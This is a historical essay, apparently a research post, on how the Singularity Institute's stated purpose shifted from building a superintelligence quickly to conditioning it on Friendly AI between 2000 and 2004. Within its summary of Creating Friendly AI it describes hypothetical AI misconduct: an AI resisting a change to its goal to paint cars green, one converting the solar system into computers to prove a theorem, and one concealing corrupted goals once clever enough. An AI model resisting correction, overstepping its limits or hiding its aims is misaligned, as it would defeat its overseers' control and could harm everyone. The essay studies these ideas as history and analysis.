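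The paper led to a new strategy. In a note added to the plan after July 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute did not currently intend to develop its AI by open-source methods, and that creating an AI industry might also be unnecessary. Instead, a private research team would design a seed AI in three stages. He said he now understood seed AI better and thought building one might take fewer resources. The old strategy would remain a fallback if the problem proved harder than he expected.

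Yudkowsky still aimed for speed. The plan kept the 2010 target and the argument about nanotechnology, and needing fewer people and less money would only have made an early date easier to reach. His stated reason for deciding against open source was that he might not need the help, rather than the concern, common now, that publishing a powerful AI would let anyone misuse it. If anything, the decision removed a safeguard he had valued in January, because engineers on a private project could not leave with the code.

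When Yudkowsky last edited the plan in April 2001, he had been circulating a version of *Creating Friendly AI* for a week. In his notes, he still directed readers to *Coding a Transhuman AI* and did not tell them that he had developed his ideas about an AI's goals since writing the plan. Perhaps he did not think an obsolete plan was worth correcting.

### The institute's first words about itself

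A search did not find the founding announcement, the articles of incorporation or any singinst.org page from 2000, though copies may well exist. *Extropians*, an index of the mailing list for August 2000, covers 1,633 messages, and none of the subject lines names the institute. Someone could have announced the founding in July, or under an unrelated subject line.

The website was probably running by 3 September, when Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins both had its address in their signatures. In the plan, Yudkowsky had told beginners to read "An Introduction to the Singularity", which is also the title he gave for the outdated introduction that the institute removed from its website in 2002. If the two were the same text, it may well have been the first thing that visitors to the site read.

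The earliest statement of purpose found is Yudkowsky's message of 3 September, in which he told the Extropians that the institute existed "to build the superintelligence". He was replying to Natasha Vita-More, whose suggestion of research into the Singularity is closer to what the institute later became. Yudkowsky added that building a superintelligence was "significantly more promising than any other course of action available", and that "time is valuable".

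Later that day, Atkins pointed out that John Smart, who ran the website singularitywatch.com, was working on "the other stuff", which included research about the Singularity and, eventually, conferences. Two of the institute's founders thus treated building a superintelligence as their job and left studying its arrival to Smart, and neither mentioned making the superintelligence safe.

Yudkowsky did discuss safety on the list that month, and by then he had begun his paper on Friendly AI. The discussion was about the "Sysop", a superintelligence, independent of human interference, that would watch over the world somewhat as a system operator manages a computer. A critic warned him not to assume that anyone understood the problems yet. Yudkowsky agreed that he was still thinking them through. He said he could write a complete set of instructions for the Sysop immediately, but only by taking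 "dangerous shortcuts", mostly relying for a time on trustworthy humans. He expected that by the time the seed AI was finished, the institute would know enough to build the necessary trustworthiness into it.

In January, he had relied on the engineers' knowledge of the AI to prevent a disaster. By September, he was treating trustworthiness as something the engineers had to learn to build. He still expected them to learn this in time, and he did not suggest slowing down in the meantime.

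The institute's home page was probably gentler than these messages. In the plan, Yudkowsky advised supporters to leave the most startling ideas out of anything written for newcomers and save them for readers who followed the links. He also said that supporters must not lie, and that nobody who later learned the whole story should feel deceived. If the institute promised on its home page only that the Singularity would help humanity, that would fit this advice and would not show that its purpose was any less ambitious.

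### The purpose at the founding

The table applies the four questions to the texts of 2000.

| Text | Does Yudkowsky want the Singularity sooner? | Which danger does he name? | What work does he promise? | How prominent is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Plan to Singularity*, January | Yes, by 2010 and preferably by 2005 | Mainly nanotechnology, with brief warnings about AI | Building AI | A long document on his personal website |
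| Announcement of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, May | He does not say | None | A theory of how to build a seed AI | A mailing-list message |
| Note on the plan, after July | He does not say, but leaves the 2010 target in place | None | A seed AI built by a private team | The top of an old document |
| Reply to Vita-More, September | Yes, because "time is valuable" | None | Building the superintelligence | A mailing-list message |
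| Message about the Sysop, September | He does not say | AI with hastily written instructions | A trustworthy AI | A mailing-list message |

On this evidence, the institute's purpose at its founding was to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. This conclusion is provisional because it depends heavily on one mailing-list reply and a plan that Yudkowsky wrote before the institute existed. A home page or founding papers from 2000 could still change it. But Atkins, a director, endorsed the reply, and in the note Yudkowsky revised the plan on the institute's behalf without changing its aim.

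The common account is therefore roughly right about the founding, though it leaves out why the founders were in a hurry. Yudkowsky wanted speed for the sake of safety, but the danger he mainly had in mind was nanotechnology, and he expected AI to protect against it. His case for haste would weaken if nanotechnological weapons failed to arrive on schedule, or if he came to see AI as the greater threat. The 150,000 deaths a day would still have been a reason to hurry, but only if the AI was going to prevent them.

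## Friendly AI in the institute's publications of 2001

In September 2000, Yudkowsky announced that he was taking a short break from *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his paper on how to build a seed AI. He wanted to write what he called "a small subpaper" on Friendly AI, which took him until June 2001.

Yudkowsky (2001) announced the first full draft on 18 April in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*. The subpaper, which was meant to be small, had reached 740 kilobytes, compared with 360 for the rest of the work it came from. Much of it was only weeks old. According to the version history in *Creating Friendly AI*, the draft grew from 437 kilobytes on 21 March to 744 less than three weeks later. In May Yudkowsky split the work in two, making safety a separate book instead of a chapter in the instructions for building an AI. The finished book was 909 kilobytes.

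The April announcement begins "The Singularity Institute is pleased to announce", so risk language had appeared in the institute's own publications by 18 April 2001, four years before the date in the common account.

### What could go wrong

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had treated AI mainly as a means of rescue. In the book, he wrote that success with Friendly AI could do unlimited good, depending on how powerful the AI became, and that failure could do unlimited harm. He said "the future of humanity" was at stake. In his chapter on policy he called AI an existential risk, one that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. He took the term from Nick Bostrom, who had ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. Bostrom's paper came out in 2002, so either Yudkowsky had seen a draft or an editor added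 the passage later, but the remark about the future of humanity does not depend on Bostrom.

Yudkowsky used the size of the stakes to decide which AI a designer should prepare for. An AI that runs a city's traffic has a few million lives in its care, and a superintelligence would have about six billion. A 0.1% chance of the superintelligence therefore puts roughly as many lives at risk as the certainty of the traffic controller. He did not want to decide such questions by arithmetic alone, but he thought the calculation showed why designers should prepare for the more powerful machine. Being cautious about the design then requires assumptions that would look reckless in a forecast:

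| Subject | A cautious forecaster assumes | A cautious designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the takeoff | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| The AI's power | It needs human cooperation to survive | It has its own nanotechnology and needs nobody |
| Mistakes in the first version | Someone can pull the plug | Even one irreparable mistake is too many |

A cautious designer also assumes that the programmers have made fundamental philosophical errors, and builds an AI that can recover from them.

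Yudkowsky did not expect the harm to come from hatred or ambition. Humans have such traits because of a long evolutionary history, and he thought they would not appear in source code by themselves. But the same is true of kindness, and in *What is Friendly AI?* the institute warned that people who assume an AI will automatically have good human qualities will not make the effort to build them in. Yudkowsky's own plan for Elisson, the seed AI of January 2000, had this fault.

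The danger was therefore bad design. The book's glossary defines "unFriendly" AI very broadly, as any AI whose makers did not follow the principles of Friendly AI or that started out Friendly and then stopped being so. This definition included any AI being built by well-meaning rivals who had never heard of the institute's theory. If an unFriendly AI were more intelligent than humans, Yudkowsky expected it to exterminate them and take them apart "for spare atoms".

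Of the possible design errors, he worried least about what he called non-malicious mistakes, in which the AI has the right goals but fails to achieve them. An AI that has harmed someone by accident will want to find the cause and fix it, so each mistake makes the next one less likely. He worried much more about errors that change what the AI wants, because the AI then has no reason to correct them.

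### How a subgoal can destroy its own purpose

The question Yudkowsky heard most often was whether an AI's subgoals might override its supergoals. A supergoal is something the AI pursues for its own sake. A subgoal is something it pursues only because it predicts that doing so will help achieve a supergoal. In a "subgoal stomp", the AI pursues a subgoal in a way that wrecks the supergoal. Yudkowsky compared this to building a tower of blocks and taking one from the bottom to put on top.

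The story of the Riemann hypothesis is an example. If the AI was meant to be Friendly, it goes wrong like this:

1. The AI's supergoal is to do what people ask without hurting anyone.
2. Someone asks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so finding one becomes a subgoal.
3. More computing power would help to find the proof, so getting it becomes a further subgoal.
4. The AI sees that it could turn the matter of the solar system into computers, and does so.
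5. Everyone dies, including the person who wanted the proof.

At the fourth step, the AI checks that its plan will provide computing power but not how the plan will affect the people it is supposed to serve. It may skip this check because looking ahead takes computing time, and an AI that makes thousands of decisions a second cannot work out all the consequences of each one. Yudkowsky's remedy is a quick estimate of how big an action is, such as how many grams of matter it affects. If the action is big, the AI looks much further ahead before it acts. It should do this both before dropping a refrigerator out of a third-storey window and before dismantling a planet.

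The check could miss a large effect made up of tiny actions. For example, an AI might damage its whole memory through a million decisions, each too small to attract attention. Yudkowsky thought that any AI capable of hurting someone would already have overcome this problem. He did not want to rely on that, so he also suggested that the programmers write code to watch for many small decisions that all do the same thing.

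He had two more reasons for confidence. An AI intelligent enough to rebuild the solar system should be intelligent enough to notice that people would mind. And if AIs were prone to this kind of mistake, researchers would see many harmless examples in the laboratory before a disastrous one.

Those defences protect only an AI that has the right supergoal. The programmers could also cause the catastrophe by making the proof the supergoal. The AI would then make no mistake by its own standards when it killed everyone, and more intelligence would only help it do so. Yudkowsky thought this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" on the programmers' part, but he saw a milder version in many proposals for controlling AI. People take a rule that serves some purpose and make it absolute, hoping to close every loophole. The AI then has the rule without its purpose, and follows the rule even where doing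 so causes harm.

An absolute goal is also hard to remove. In *What is Friendly AI?*, the institute imagined an AI in a car factory whose supergoal is to paint cars green. When the factory decides to switch to red, the AI predicts that accepting the new goal would mean fewer green cars, so it resists. The institute's solution was to have the AI treat its goals the way it treats facts learned from people. If a programmer types that the sky is blue, a sensible AI takes this as evidence about the sky and revises its belief when the programmer adds that the sky is not blue at night. An AI with what the institute called probabilistic supergoals would regard "paint cars green" as its best estimate of what it ought to do, and would accept a correction. Programmers would have to design the AI this way early on, because an AI that already had absolute goals would resist being redesigned.

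The argument about harmless mistakes in the laboratory does not fit well with a takeoff that lasts only hours. The programmers would have to see the warning signs while the AI was still weak, and a weak AI's mistakes may be unlike a strong one's. In the worst case Yudkowsky described, a young AI makes an innocent error that ruins its goals, nobody notices, and the effects appear only once the AI is clever enough to hide them. He suggested making the AI better at finding faults in its own code, making its goals harder to ruin with one error, and giving the programmers better ways to detect errors, but he did not suggest waiting until these methods had been shown to work.

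### The policy chapter

The chapter on what society should do takes up 34 of the 740 kilobytes in the April draft, less than 5%. Yudkowsky put his verdicts in the headings, with a minus sign after "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" and a plus sign after "Selective support".

Yudkowsky began by comparing Friendly AI with other technologies and with unFriendly AI. He expected Friendliness to need little extra programming, so he thought a careless project would gain less by skipping it than it might gain from better funding or cleverer researchers. A careful project could still lose its lead through a "controlled ascent", his term for holding the AI back while it grew past human intelligence. He wanted any project that used one to finish it quickly, so that a less careful project could not overtake it.

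He opposed regulation partly because he believed the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to solve Friendliness. If Congress or a committee took over, he thought it would enforce whatever sounded most plausible to its members. He expected this to be something like Asimov's laws, because people find absolute rules reassuring. A review board could do some good if one of the leading projects was even less competent than the board, but it would also impose its ideas on all the others. He did not want his own book made into law either, because he expected to improve the theory and thought politics would slow this down.

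Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could enforce good rules. He contrasted AI with nanotechnology, for which the Foresight Institute, which promoted the field, had published guidelines. One was that a self-replicating device should encrypt its blueprint, so that a copying error would scramble it and the device could not evolve. An inspector can check whether a device does this. Yudkowsky thought making an AI Friendly was more like writing well-organised software. A law can force programmers to write code that looks well organised, but it cannot make them understand the idea. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge how well a project was doing, perhaps aided by a list of tests and design features.

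The argument about the brightest researchers conflicts with another part of the chapter. Yudkowsky expected faster computers to reduce the intelligence needed to build an AI, and he acknowledged that funding might eventually matter more than talent. A rich project with mediocre researchers could then take the lead, and nothing would ensure that they cared about Friendliness or understood it. In that case, he wrote, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory. He was therefore relying on persuasion where others wanted laws, and he did not say how it would work on researchers who refused to listen.

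Yudkowsky argued that nobody could achieve relinquishment, and explained why AI was a harder case than cloning or genetically modified food. Opponents of those technologies can succeed by keeping them rare, but opponents of AI or nanotechnology would have to prevent anyone from developing it even once. He admitted that a delay of a few years might be worth having, but only if it was worth letting a country or group that ignored the ban develop the technology first.

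He thought a failed attempt to stop AI would do harm. A ban would stop academics from spreading the theory of Friendly AI, drive projects out of public view and slow AI down while computers kept improving. Even an unsuccessful campaign would spread the idea that AI is evil, which would probably make it harder to interest researchers and companies in the theory. He did not expect the campaigners to notice this harm, because people who believe they can stop a technology do not plan for its arrival. He wrote that when people hear of a threat, they run the other way, even if a ten-degree change of course would be safer.

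Yudkowsky recommended "selective support", choosing the technology you want and helping it along. Supporters of a ban achieve nothing until they have the political power to pass it, but with selective support every extra person or donation helps a little. The institute was already following this strategy by running its own Friendly AI project, urging other projects to adopt the theory and spreading the book. He wrote that the aim was to "accelerate" Friendly AI, both in absolute terms and relative to other important developments.

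The institute therefore still wanted AI sooner, but it now spoke of accelerating Friendly AI specifically. In an FAQ answer, Yudkowsky wrote that trying hard to develop Friendly AI was safer than any other strategy, including waiting to develop it or trying to develop another technology first, and added, "That's why the Singularity Institute exists."

### What outsiders heard

On 19 April, the day after Yudkowsky announced the draft, *Wired* reported on the institute under the headline "Making HAL Your Pal", a reference to the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The reporter, Declan McCullagh, sent part of Yudkowsky's reply to his own mailing list, and Leitl (2001), in *Fwd: FC: More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, forwarded it to another. In the reply, Yudkowsky quotes the article's summary, which says that the institute claims to know what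 will keep an AI friendly once it is far smarter than humans. Readers new to the institute would have seen it presented as an organisation concerned with the safety of AI.

Yudkowsky praised the headline and the summary but thought the article had too much about his life and too little about the theory, and he would have liked at least a mention of probabilistic supergoals. He also defended the institute against people who were angry that it had no code. He said it was begging for the money to start writing some, and meanwhile "we do what we can to make the Singularity safer". The remark is evidence that the institute still saw programming an AI as its main task. It is weaker evidence that safety was just something to do until the funding arrived, because he was answering a complaint about code and had just spent months on safety when he could have been working on the design of the AI.

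The institute published its *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* on 15 June, together with the finished book. McCullagh had already written in the subject line of his message that the group had released "Friendly AI guidelines", which could mislead anyone dating the institute's documents.

In between, on 3 May, the institute's introduction to the subject, *What is Friendly AI?*, appeared on the website KurzweilAI.net. In its last section, "Today, Not tomorrow", the institute said it believed that someone could create true AI within ten years, but admitted that this was not a conservative estimate. That meant 2011, only a year later than the target in *The Plan to Singularity*. The institute now treated the urgency as a reason to start on safety at once. It compared the problem to the millennium bug, which programmers could have avoided cheaply by storing years as four digits from the beginning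 but which was very expensive to correct later. It knew of only one existing project advanced enough to take even the first steps towards Friendliness, but thought there might soon be a dozen.

The institute was also less certain here than *Wired*'s summary suggested. It said that creating a Friendly AI looked possible, but that the field was not advanced enough to be sure. It still called Friendly AI "the best technology to develop first", because AI was the only invention that people could, in theory, give a conscience. The institute was therefore recommending that people hurry to build something it did not yet know how to make safe, a risk that readers might accept if they shared its fear of nanotechnology.

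The Guidelines were for other people building AI. Yudkowsky describes them as the institute's recommendations for developing Friendly AI, including features that projects might soon need in order to add more safeguards later. The book provided the background. A search did not find the text of the Guidelines, although the later PDF of the book links to a capture from July 2011. Hibbard (2003), who thought the institute had left its key terms undefined, quotes some of the wording in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, including "changes to supergoal content" and "programmers' intentions". The institute therefore probably recommended giving AIs goals that people could correct, as in the example of the green cars.

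In the institute's founding messages of September 2000, Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins said only that it would build a superintelligence itself. By June 2001, it was also using the Guidelines to try to influence how everyone else built one.

### Flare

Yudkowsky was the institute's only researcher, so Flare, the programming language that was to be the first product of the 2000 plan, had to wait while he wrote a long book on safety. The day after he announced the draft, a volunteer, Adrian Tymes, said on a mailing list that he had offered to help with the software and that Yudkowsky had asked him to wait. Yudkowsky replied that work on Flare could not begin until someone was available to run it full time, and that he had been too busy with "Friendly AI".

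The institute returned to Flare a month after releasing the book. On 16 July, Yudkowsky (2001), in *PROJ: Flare*, described it as a language that the institute "would like to have on hand for AI". The project still had no funding, but Yudkowsky no longer insisted on a full-time leader, and a programmer in Atlanta was interested in leading it as a part-time volunteer. Yudkowsky warned that the official launch might be some time away, but eight days later, in *Fwd: flare announcement* (2001), he reported that the institute's board had chosen Dmitriy Myshkin to lead the project. Myshkin hoped that Flare would speed up the institute's seed AI project. KurzweilAI reported the news the same day in *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001).

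Flare was meant to improve on existing languages in how it stored programs. In LISP, a language popular with AI researchers, the meaning of an item in a program often depends on its position in a list, so inserting an item can change the meaning of those after it. Flare would store programs as XML, a format in which every item has a label, so a programmer or an AI could attach notes to any part of a program without affecting the rest.

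The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) describes how a young AI might use notes attached to its code, written in the Flare language, to improve itself. Suppose the AI wants to make one of its own functions faster. The function has a note that it must not affect anything outside itself, and another that contains a set of tests. The AI reads the notes, changes the code and runs it. If the new version breaks the rule, Flare reports an error. Otherwise, the AI runs the tests to see whether the change was an improvement. Without such a language, the AI would have to understand raw machine code before it could improve anything. But the institute thought that nine-tenths or more of the difficulty of self-improving AI lay in cognitive science rather than in the programming language.

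The rules in this example protect the program from bad changes, so they don't safeguard people the way probabilistic supergoals do. The institute was preparing the tools for self-improvement separately from its theory of what goals a self-improving AI should have.

The institute seems to have expected to need those tools soon. In an overview of Flare that it copyrighted, the Singularity Institute (2001) said it would probably begin programming its AI before Flare was ready, in which case it would write the prototype in Python, an existing language. The overview names Myshkin as leader and gives late August as the hoped-for date of Flare's first line of code, so it probably dates from the four or five weeks after the launch. The institute, which saw no need to choose between speed and safety, ends the overview by wishing volunteers a warm feeling from helping to bring about "a swifter and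 safer Singularity".

### A new condition on the old purpose

In 2001 the institute gave two accounts of why it was created. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that it "was created in the belief that Friendly AI" was the best challenge to confront first. In *Goals of Flare*, the Singularity Institute called itself an organisation created to build "a true Artificial Intelligence" far ahead of its time. The second account fits the messages of September 2000 much better. In the first, written less than a year after the founding, Yudkowsky seems to have presented his newer concern as the original reason for it.

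The accounts are compatible as statements of what the institute wanted in 2001, because a Friendly AI is still an AI. The institute's purpose was to create a superintelligence that would protect humanity from other technologies and help people live without involuntary pain or death, and safety was a condition that the AI had to meet. The institute would therefore have carried on even if nobody else had been working on AI, whereas an organisation that existed only to reduce the danger from AI would have had nothing to do.

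The condition changed Yudkowsky's reasoning about uploading. In January 2000 he had ruled it out as a route to the Singularity because it would take too long. In the book, he wrote that even someone with a working uploading machine should prefer to let a Friendly AI go first, because it should be more trustworthy than any human. He proposed to test the AI's trustworthiness with "wisdom tournaments", in which it works out what it would have done if it had false information, deliberate errors in its morals and only half its mind running. If it still chose well, people could have some confidence in it.

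But Yudkowsky wrote that people might have to launch an AI that was less thoroughly Friendly than they would like, if waiting would improve it only a little compared with the risk of a catastrophe in the meantime. Suppose that an AI has a 10% chance of going wrong today and that another year's work would reduce this to 8%. If there is a 5% chance that a war fought with nanotechnology will destroy humanity during that year, launching now gives a 90% chance of a good outcome and waiting gives 0.95 × 0.92, or about 87%. If the chance of war is only 1%, waiting is slightly better, at about 91%. In January 2000, Yudkowsky had thought that humanity was in no position to be picky about the kind of Singularity it got. He now counted unFriendly AI among the dangers to humanity and wanted to be as picky as the other dangers allowed.

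In 2001, therefore, the institute still aimed to hasten the Singularity, but on the new condition that the AI be Friendly. The strongest evidence for a larger change is that Yudkowsky, its only researcher, put off programming for most of a year to work on safety. However, he went back to the tools for building an AI within weeks of finishing the book. As long as he expected the condition to require so little extra programming, the institute did not have to decide whether it would give up an early Singularity to meet it.

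## The website from 2002 to 2004

After *Creating Friendly AI*, the institute went back to the question of how to build an AI. On 7 April 2002 it released *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for a forthcoming book. According to Wikipedia's November 2005 article on Yudkowsky, this was still the most detailed public version of the institute's theory of AI.

Yudkowsky also still thought that people should hasten the Singularity. In June, in a mailing-list post titled *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) complained about Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose books had popularized the idea. Kurzweil extrapolated from past progress in computing and concluded that smarter-than-human machines were inevitable, which in Yudkowsky's opinion left nothing for anyone to do. He objected that Kurzweil was neither using his own resources to accelerate the Singularity nor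 urging others to do so, and suggested that Kurzweil call on students to enter the relevant professions or give "a few bucks" to research on modelling the brain.

In the same message, Yudkowsky distinguished between improving the chances of a Singularity and improving the chances of "a positive Singularity", noting that a Singularity could go wrong. He wished he knew how to turn people with ideas into people with causes. Less than four months later, the institute had a website meant to do this.

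### What went online in October 2002

Yudkowsky announced the upgrade on 1 October. The institute had moved to a new internet provider and added a large amount of material, including:

- "What is the Singularity?" and "Why Work Toward the Singularity"
- an FAQ about the institute
- "Why Small Donations Matter"
- 12 short introductory articles, on subjects from seed AI and AI theory to activism, nanotechnology and uploading

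Friendly AI was one of the subjects of the short articles, but judging by the list, safety did not dominate the new site. Most of the other articles were about AI in general, other technologies, or the effort to reach the Singularity.

The first two pages replaced "An Introduction to the Singularity", which Yudkowsky called "now-outdated". He did not say what was outdated, and a search found no copy. If it was the introduction he had recommended in *The Plan to Singularity*, it was older than the institute. Its account of AI, its plans or its view of the dangers could have been out of date, so its removal is not evidence of a change of purpose.

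The replacements mattered more than most pages on the site because they were what the Wikipedia article calls the institute's "two main introductory pieces", a status they still had in late 2005. The search also found no archived copy of the home page from these years, so "Why Work Toward the Singularity" is the best available guide to what the institute told newcomers about its purpose.

### One sentence with three aims

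People who think the institute began by trying to speed up AI often quote its statement that it existed "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". The fullest surviving text is in the comments on Fight Aging!, where Kip copied it in spring 2006 during the argument with Tyler Emerson.

The sentence almost certainly comes from "Why Work Toward the Singularity". Kip gave the address of the page, which ends in "why-singularity", and quoted several other lines from it. One of them, "Why is the Singularity worth doing?", also opens the extract from "Why Work Toward the Singularity" in *Singularity Summit 09*. Yudkowsky probably wrote the page, since the LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper*, a reading list on a site for an online community he founded, lists it among his writings.

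The page was online by 1 October 2002. The date of the sentence is less certain, because the earliest copy found is Kip's and someone could have edited the page before then. But Emerson told Kip that some of the site's content was "four or five years out of date", which would mean 2001 or 2002, so October 2002 is the most likely date for the sentence.

The institute said that it existed to carry out "the mission of the Singularity-aware", which it divided into three parts.

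The first was to accelerate the Singularity for the sake of its benefits, with no danger given as the reason for hurrying. Elsewhere on the page, the institute compared asking what problems the Singularity would solve to asking Benjamin Franklin to predict electronics from his experiments with electricity. It did name some minimum benefits. With advanced nanotechnology, for example, people might produce a million tons of bananas on a whim. Smarter people could also work out what was worth having, which material abundance alone would not help them do.

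The second part was to close a "window of vulnerability", the period in which humanity's technology becomes more powerful while its intelligence stays the same. This aim is protective, but it is also another argument for speed, because the sooner people or machines become more intelligent, the sooner the window closes. The institute did not say which technologies made humanity vulnerable, but nanotechnology is the obvious candidate, given Yudkowsky's fears about it in 2000.

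The third was to protect "the integrity of the Singularity". The institute wanted the projects that finally brought it about to act "in full awareness of the implications" and without being distracted from their responsibilities. Only here did the institute suggest that the Singularity itself could go wrong, and it did not mention AI or say what would happen if a project was careless. A newcomer could easily have taken "integrity" to mean honest motives. The institute explained the word better in the FAQ extract in the May 2004 bulletin, where it equated protecting the Singularity's integrity with Friendly AI.

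As a whole, the sentence summarizes the institute's 2001 position. It puts the benefits first and the condition that the AI be Friendly last, an order that a reader of *Creating Friendly AI* might not expect.

Kip copied out all three parts but repeated only the first when he summed up his complaint. Quoting only that part accurately conveys the institute's wish for speed, but makes it look as if the institute had not thought about safety at all.

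The rest of what Kip quoted is mostly a call for recruits. The institute wrote that the Singularity would ideally have a movement about as large as environmentalism or the earlier civil-rights movement, but at the time it had "a tiny handful of people". The institute was restating Yudkowsky's complaint about Kurzweil for the public when it told readers that the Singularity was something people could "actually go out and do", rather than something that would happen to them anyway.

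### The sentence is still there in 2011

After their argument in 2006, Emerson told Kip that he hoped to update the site once the Singularity Summit was over and the institute had hired more staff, but only if that was the best use of their time. The page was on the Summit's reading list in 2009, and the sentence was still online around 2011.

By 2010, outsiders had a different idea of the institute from the one a reader would have got from "Why Work Toward the Singularity". *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the institute's mission as lowering the risks of creating AI that far exceeds human abilities. The writer had learned about the institute from two blogs and a conversation with its president, Michael Vassar.

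A supporter who had decided to give the institute money then read its website more carefully. The supporter thought the sentence about accelerating the Singularity was rash and did not fit the rest of the site, and emailed the institute to ask about it. The institute replied that the sentence was out of date and did not accurately reflect its current position. When the supporter described this in an online discussion, an institute staff member agreed that parts of the site were old and asked for a list of pages to correct.

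Someone else in the discussion defended the original wording and argued that the complaint was a misunderstanding. They said "Singularity" in that sentence had meant a good Singularity, and people had left out the adjective for brevity. In their view, the institute had since spread the idea of a bad Singularity so successfully that readers no longer took the word in its old sense.

Another participant answered with the next lines of the page, where the institute wrote that a Singularity effort with a strong vision of the future could support technologies such as brain-computer interfaces and self-improving AI. The institute said humanity might then make the transition "a few years earlier", saving millions of people who would otherwise have died.

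Those lines support part of the defence. An earlier Singularity saves lives only if it is a good one, so the institute must have been thinking of a good one. Yudkowsky had written "a positive Singularity" that June to make the distinction, but he might well have dropped the adjective in an introduction for newcomers.

They don't support the idea that the institute had been talking about safety all along. In this passage, the institute describes the benefit of its work as time, and doesn't claim that its efforts would make a good outcome more likely. An organisation mainly worried about AI would be expected to make that claim to its donors.

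At 150,000 deaths a day, a Singularity that arrived three years earlier would save about 165 million lives, less than 3% of the six billion people then alive. If hurrying raised by three percentage points the chance that an AI would kill everyone, it would on average cause more deaths than it prevented. Anyone who took that danger seriously would have to ask how much risk the hurry added, but the institute did not raise the question in these lines. Yudkowsky later admitted, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, that even after he had acknowledged the need for Friendly AI, he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure".

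The institute's own answer in 2011 was therefore more accurate than the defence. The sentence was meant literally when it was written, and the institute had since changed its mind.

### Hibbard's objection

Yudkowsky was much blunter about AI with people who already knew the subject. In May 2003, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard posted a critique of the institute's Guidelines and of *Creating Friendly AI* to two mailing lists. He thought the institute's fundamental error was to neglect politics.

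Hibbard expected the Singularity to change who held power, and he thought those who already had it would try to control the outcome. Idealistic individuals might make the breakthroughs, he argued, but the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on a researcher's $5,000 machine. The corporations and governments that owned those computers would choose the AIs' values. Corporations would have them pursue profit, and governments would have them pursue political and military goals. A government might also seize a breakthrough and forbid the researchers to publish it, as had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement could force these organisations to build AI in everyone's interests. He wanted AI to be regulated, with an agency to monitor its development and enforce the rules.

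He thought the vagueness of the Guidelines was part of the same problem, because if the institute did not define words such as "good" and "mistaken", a rich organisation could define them to suit itself.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day, in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that "The problem is people doing it by accident." Hibbard worried about who would give the AI its orders. Yudkowsky thought this assumed that an AI would do what its owners intended, which nobody yet knew how to ensure. He argued that a corporation that tried to build an AI devoted to profit would get a catastrophe rather than a world arranged for its shareholders, because the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said". He therefore described people who fought over an AI's values as fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

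He also thought that anyone who learned how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that represented humanity fairly, and would understand the problem too well to want anything pettier. This is the weakest part of his reply because it assumes that technical skill brings wisdom. Hibbard had already objected that trusting individuals' good intentions has proved dangerous in the past.

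Much of the disagreement was about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky wrote that Hibbard's proposals made sense if many organisations had AI of roughly the same kind, if it improved gradually, and if a government inspector could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. He expected one AI to improve itself very rapidly and leave the others behind. He conceded that if programs had large social effects but could not improve themselves in this way, he might write the matter off "as ordinary politics".

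Yudkowsky conceded more in his answer to the complaint about vague terms. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" and agreed it was alarming that he did not have the full theory. He also said that no guidelines he wrote could make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject deeply enough to have written them themselves. Less than two years earlier, the institute had published guidelines to help other projects make their AI Friendly. Yudkowsky now thought those guidelines could help only people willing to spend a great deal of time learning the theory.

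The argument continued for weeks. The institute asked Hibbard to draft a regulation that a government could enforce, and he did. The draft did not change Yudkowsky's opinion of governments. On 29 May, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote in the same thread that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard compared the institute's side to the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s, and thought it had shown contempt for democracy and ordinary people.

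Both men could have been right about the danger, because an organisation may want an AI for selfish purposes and also fail to build one that serves those purposes. And if nobody could make AI safe, regulators could have concentrated on stopping people from building it, without needing to judge anyone's theory of morality. Yudkowsky had ruled this out in 2001 because he thought nobody could enforce it, though it is close to what MIRI now asks governments to do.

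By May 2003, Yudkowsky was publicly saying that AI could destroy the world by accident, in messages that carried the institute's name under his signature. But he was writing to two specialist mailing lists, while visitors to the website were reading about saving millions of lives by bringing the Singularity a few years sooner.

### "Why We Need Friendly AI"

The Singularity Institute added the warning to its website in the spring of 2004. Its bulletin of 18 May listed "Why We Need Friendly AI" among the new pages and summarised it as "Why Moore's Law is no friend to Friendly AI research". Moore's law is the observation that computer chips become more powerful at a steady, rapid rate. Yudkowsky had argued since 2001 that this growth would help people build AI but not help them make it safe.

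According to the Wikipedia article, the page was an edited transcript of a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2003 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute's supporters. The talk was then titled "Foundations of Order", and the article says it was about seed AI as a new source of order in the world, different from evolution, with humans as a transitional case. A search did not find the text, so the warning may have been in the talk or may have been added in editing. The title that emphasised the warning is known only from 2004.

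In the bulletin, the institute also sought donors to match up to $10,000 in contributions towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and it sent readers to the page to learn why his research was worth paying for. Its argument for donating was now that someone had to finish the theory of Friendly AI.

### A project that had to wait

In the same bulletin, the institute announced that it would not start any project that might threaten humanity's survival until someone had proved that "the net result will be a positive one". In 2001, Yudkowsky had accepted in *Creating Friendly AI* that people might have to launch an imperfect AI if waiting was more dangerous. The new policy was much stricter, requiring proof before starting the project as well as before launching the finished AI.

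The policy immediately affected the schedule. The institute reported that its design for a seed AI was close to completion but that "a great deal of work" remained on the theory of Friendliness. By the institute's own account, safety was now holding the project up, although Yudkowsky had once expected it to add little time to a careful project.

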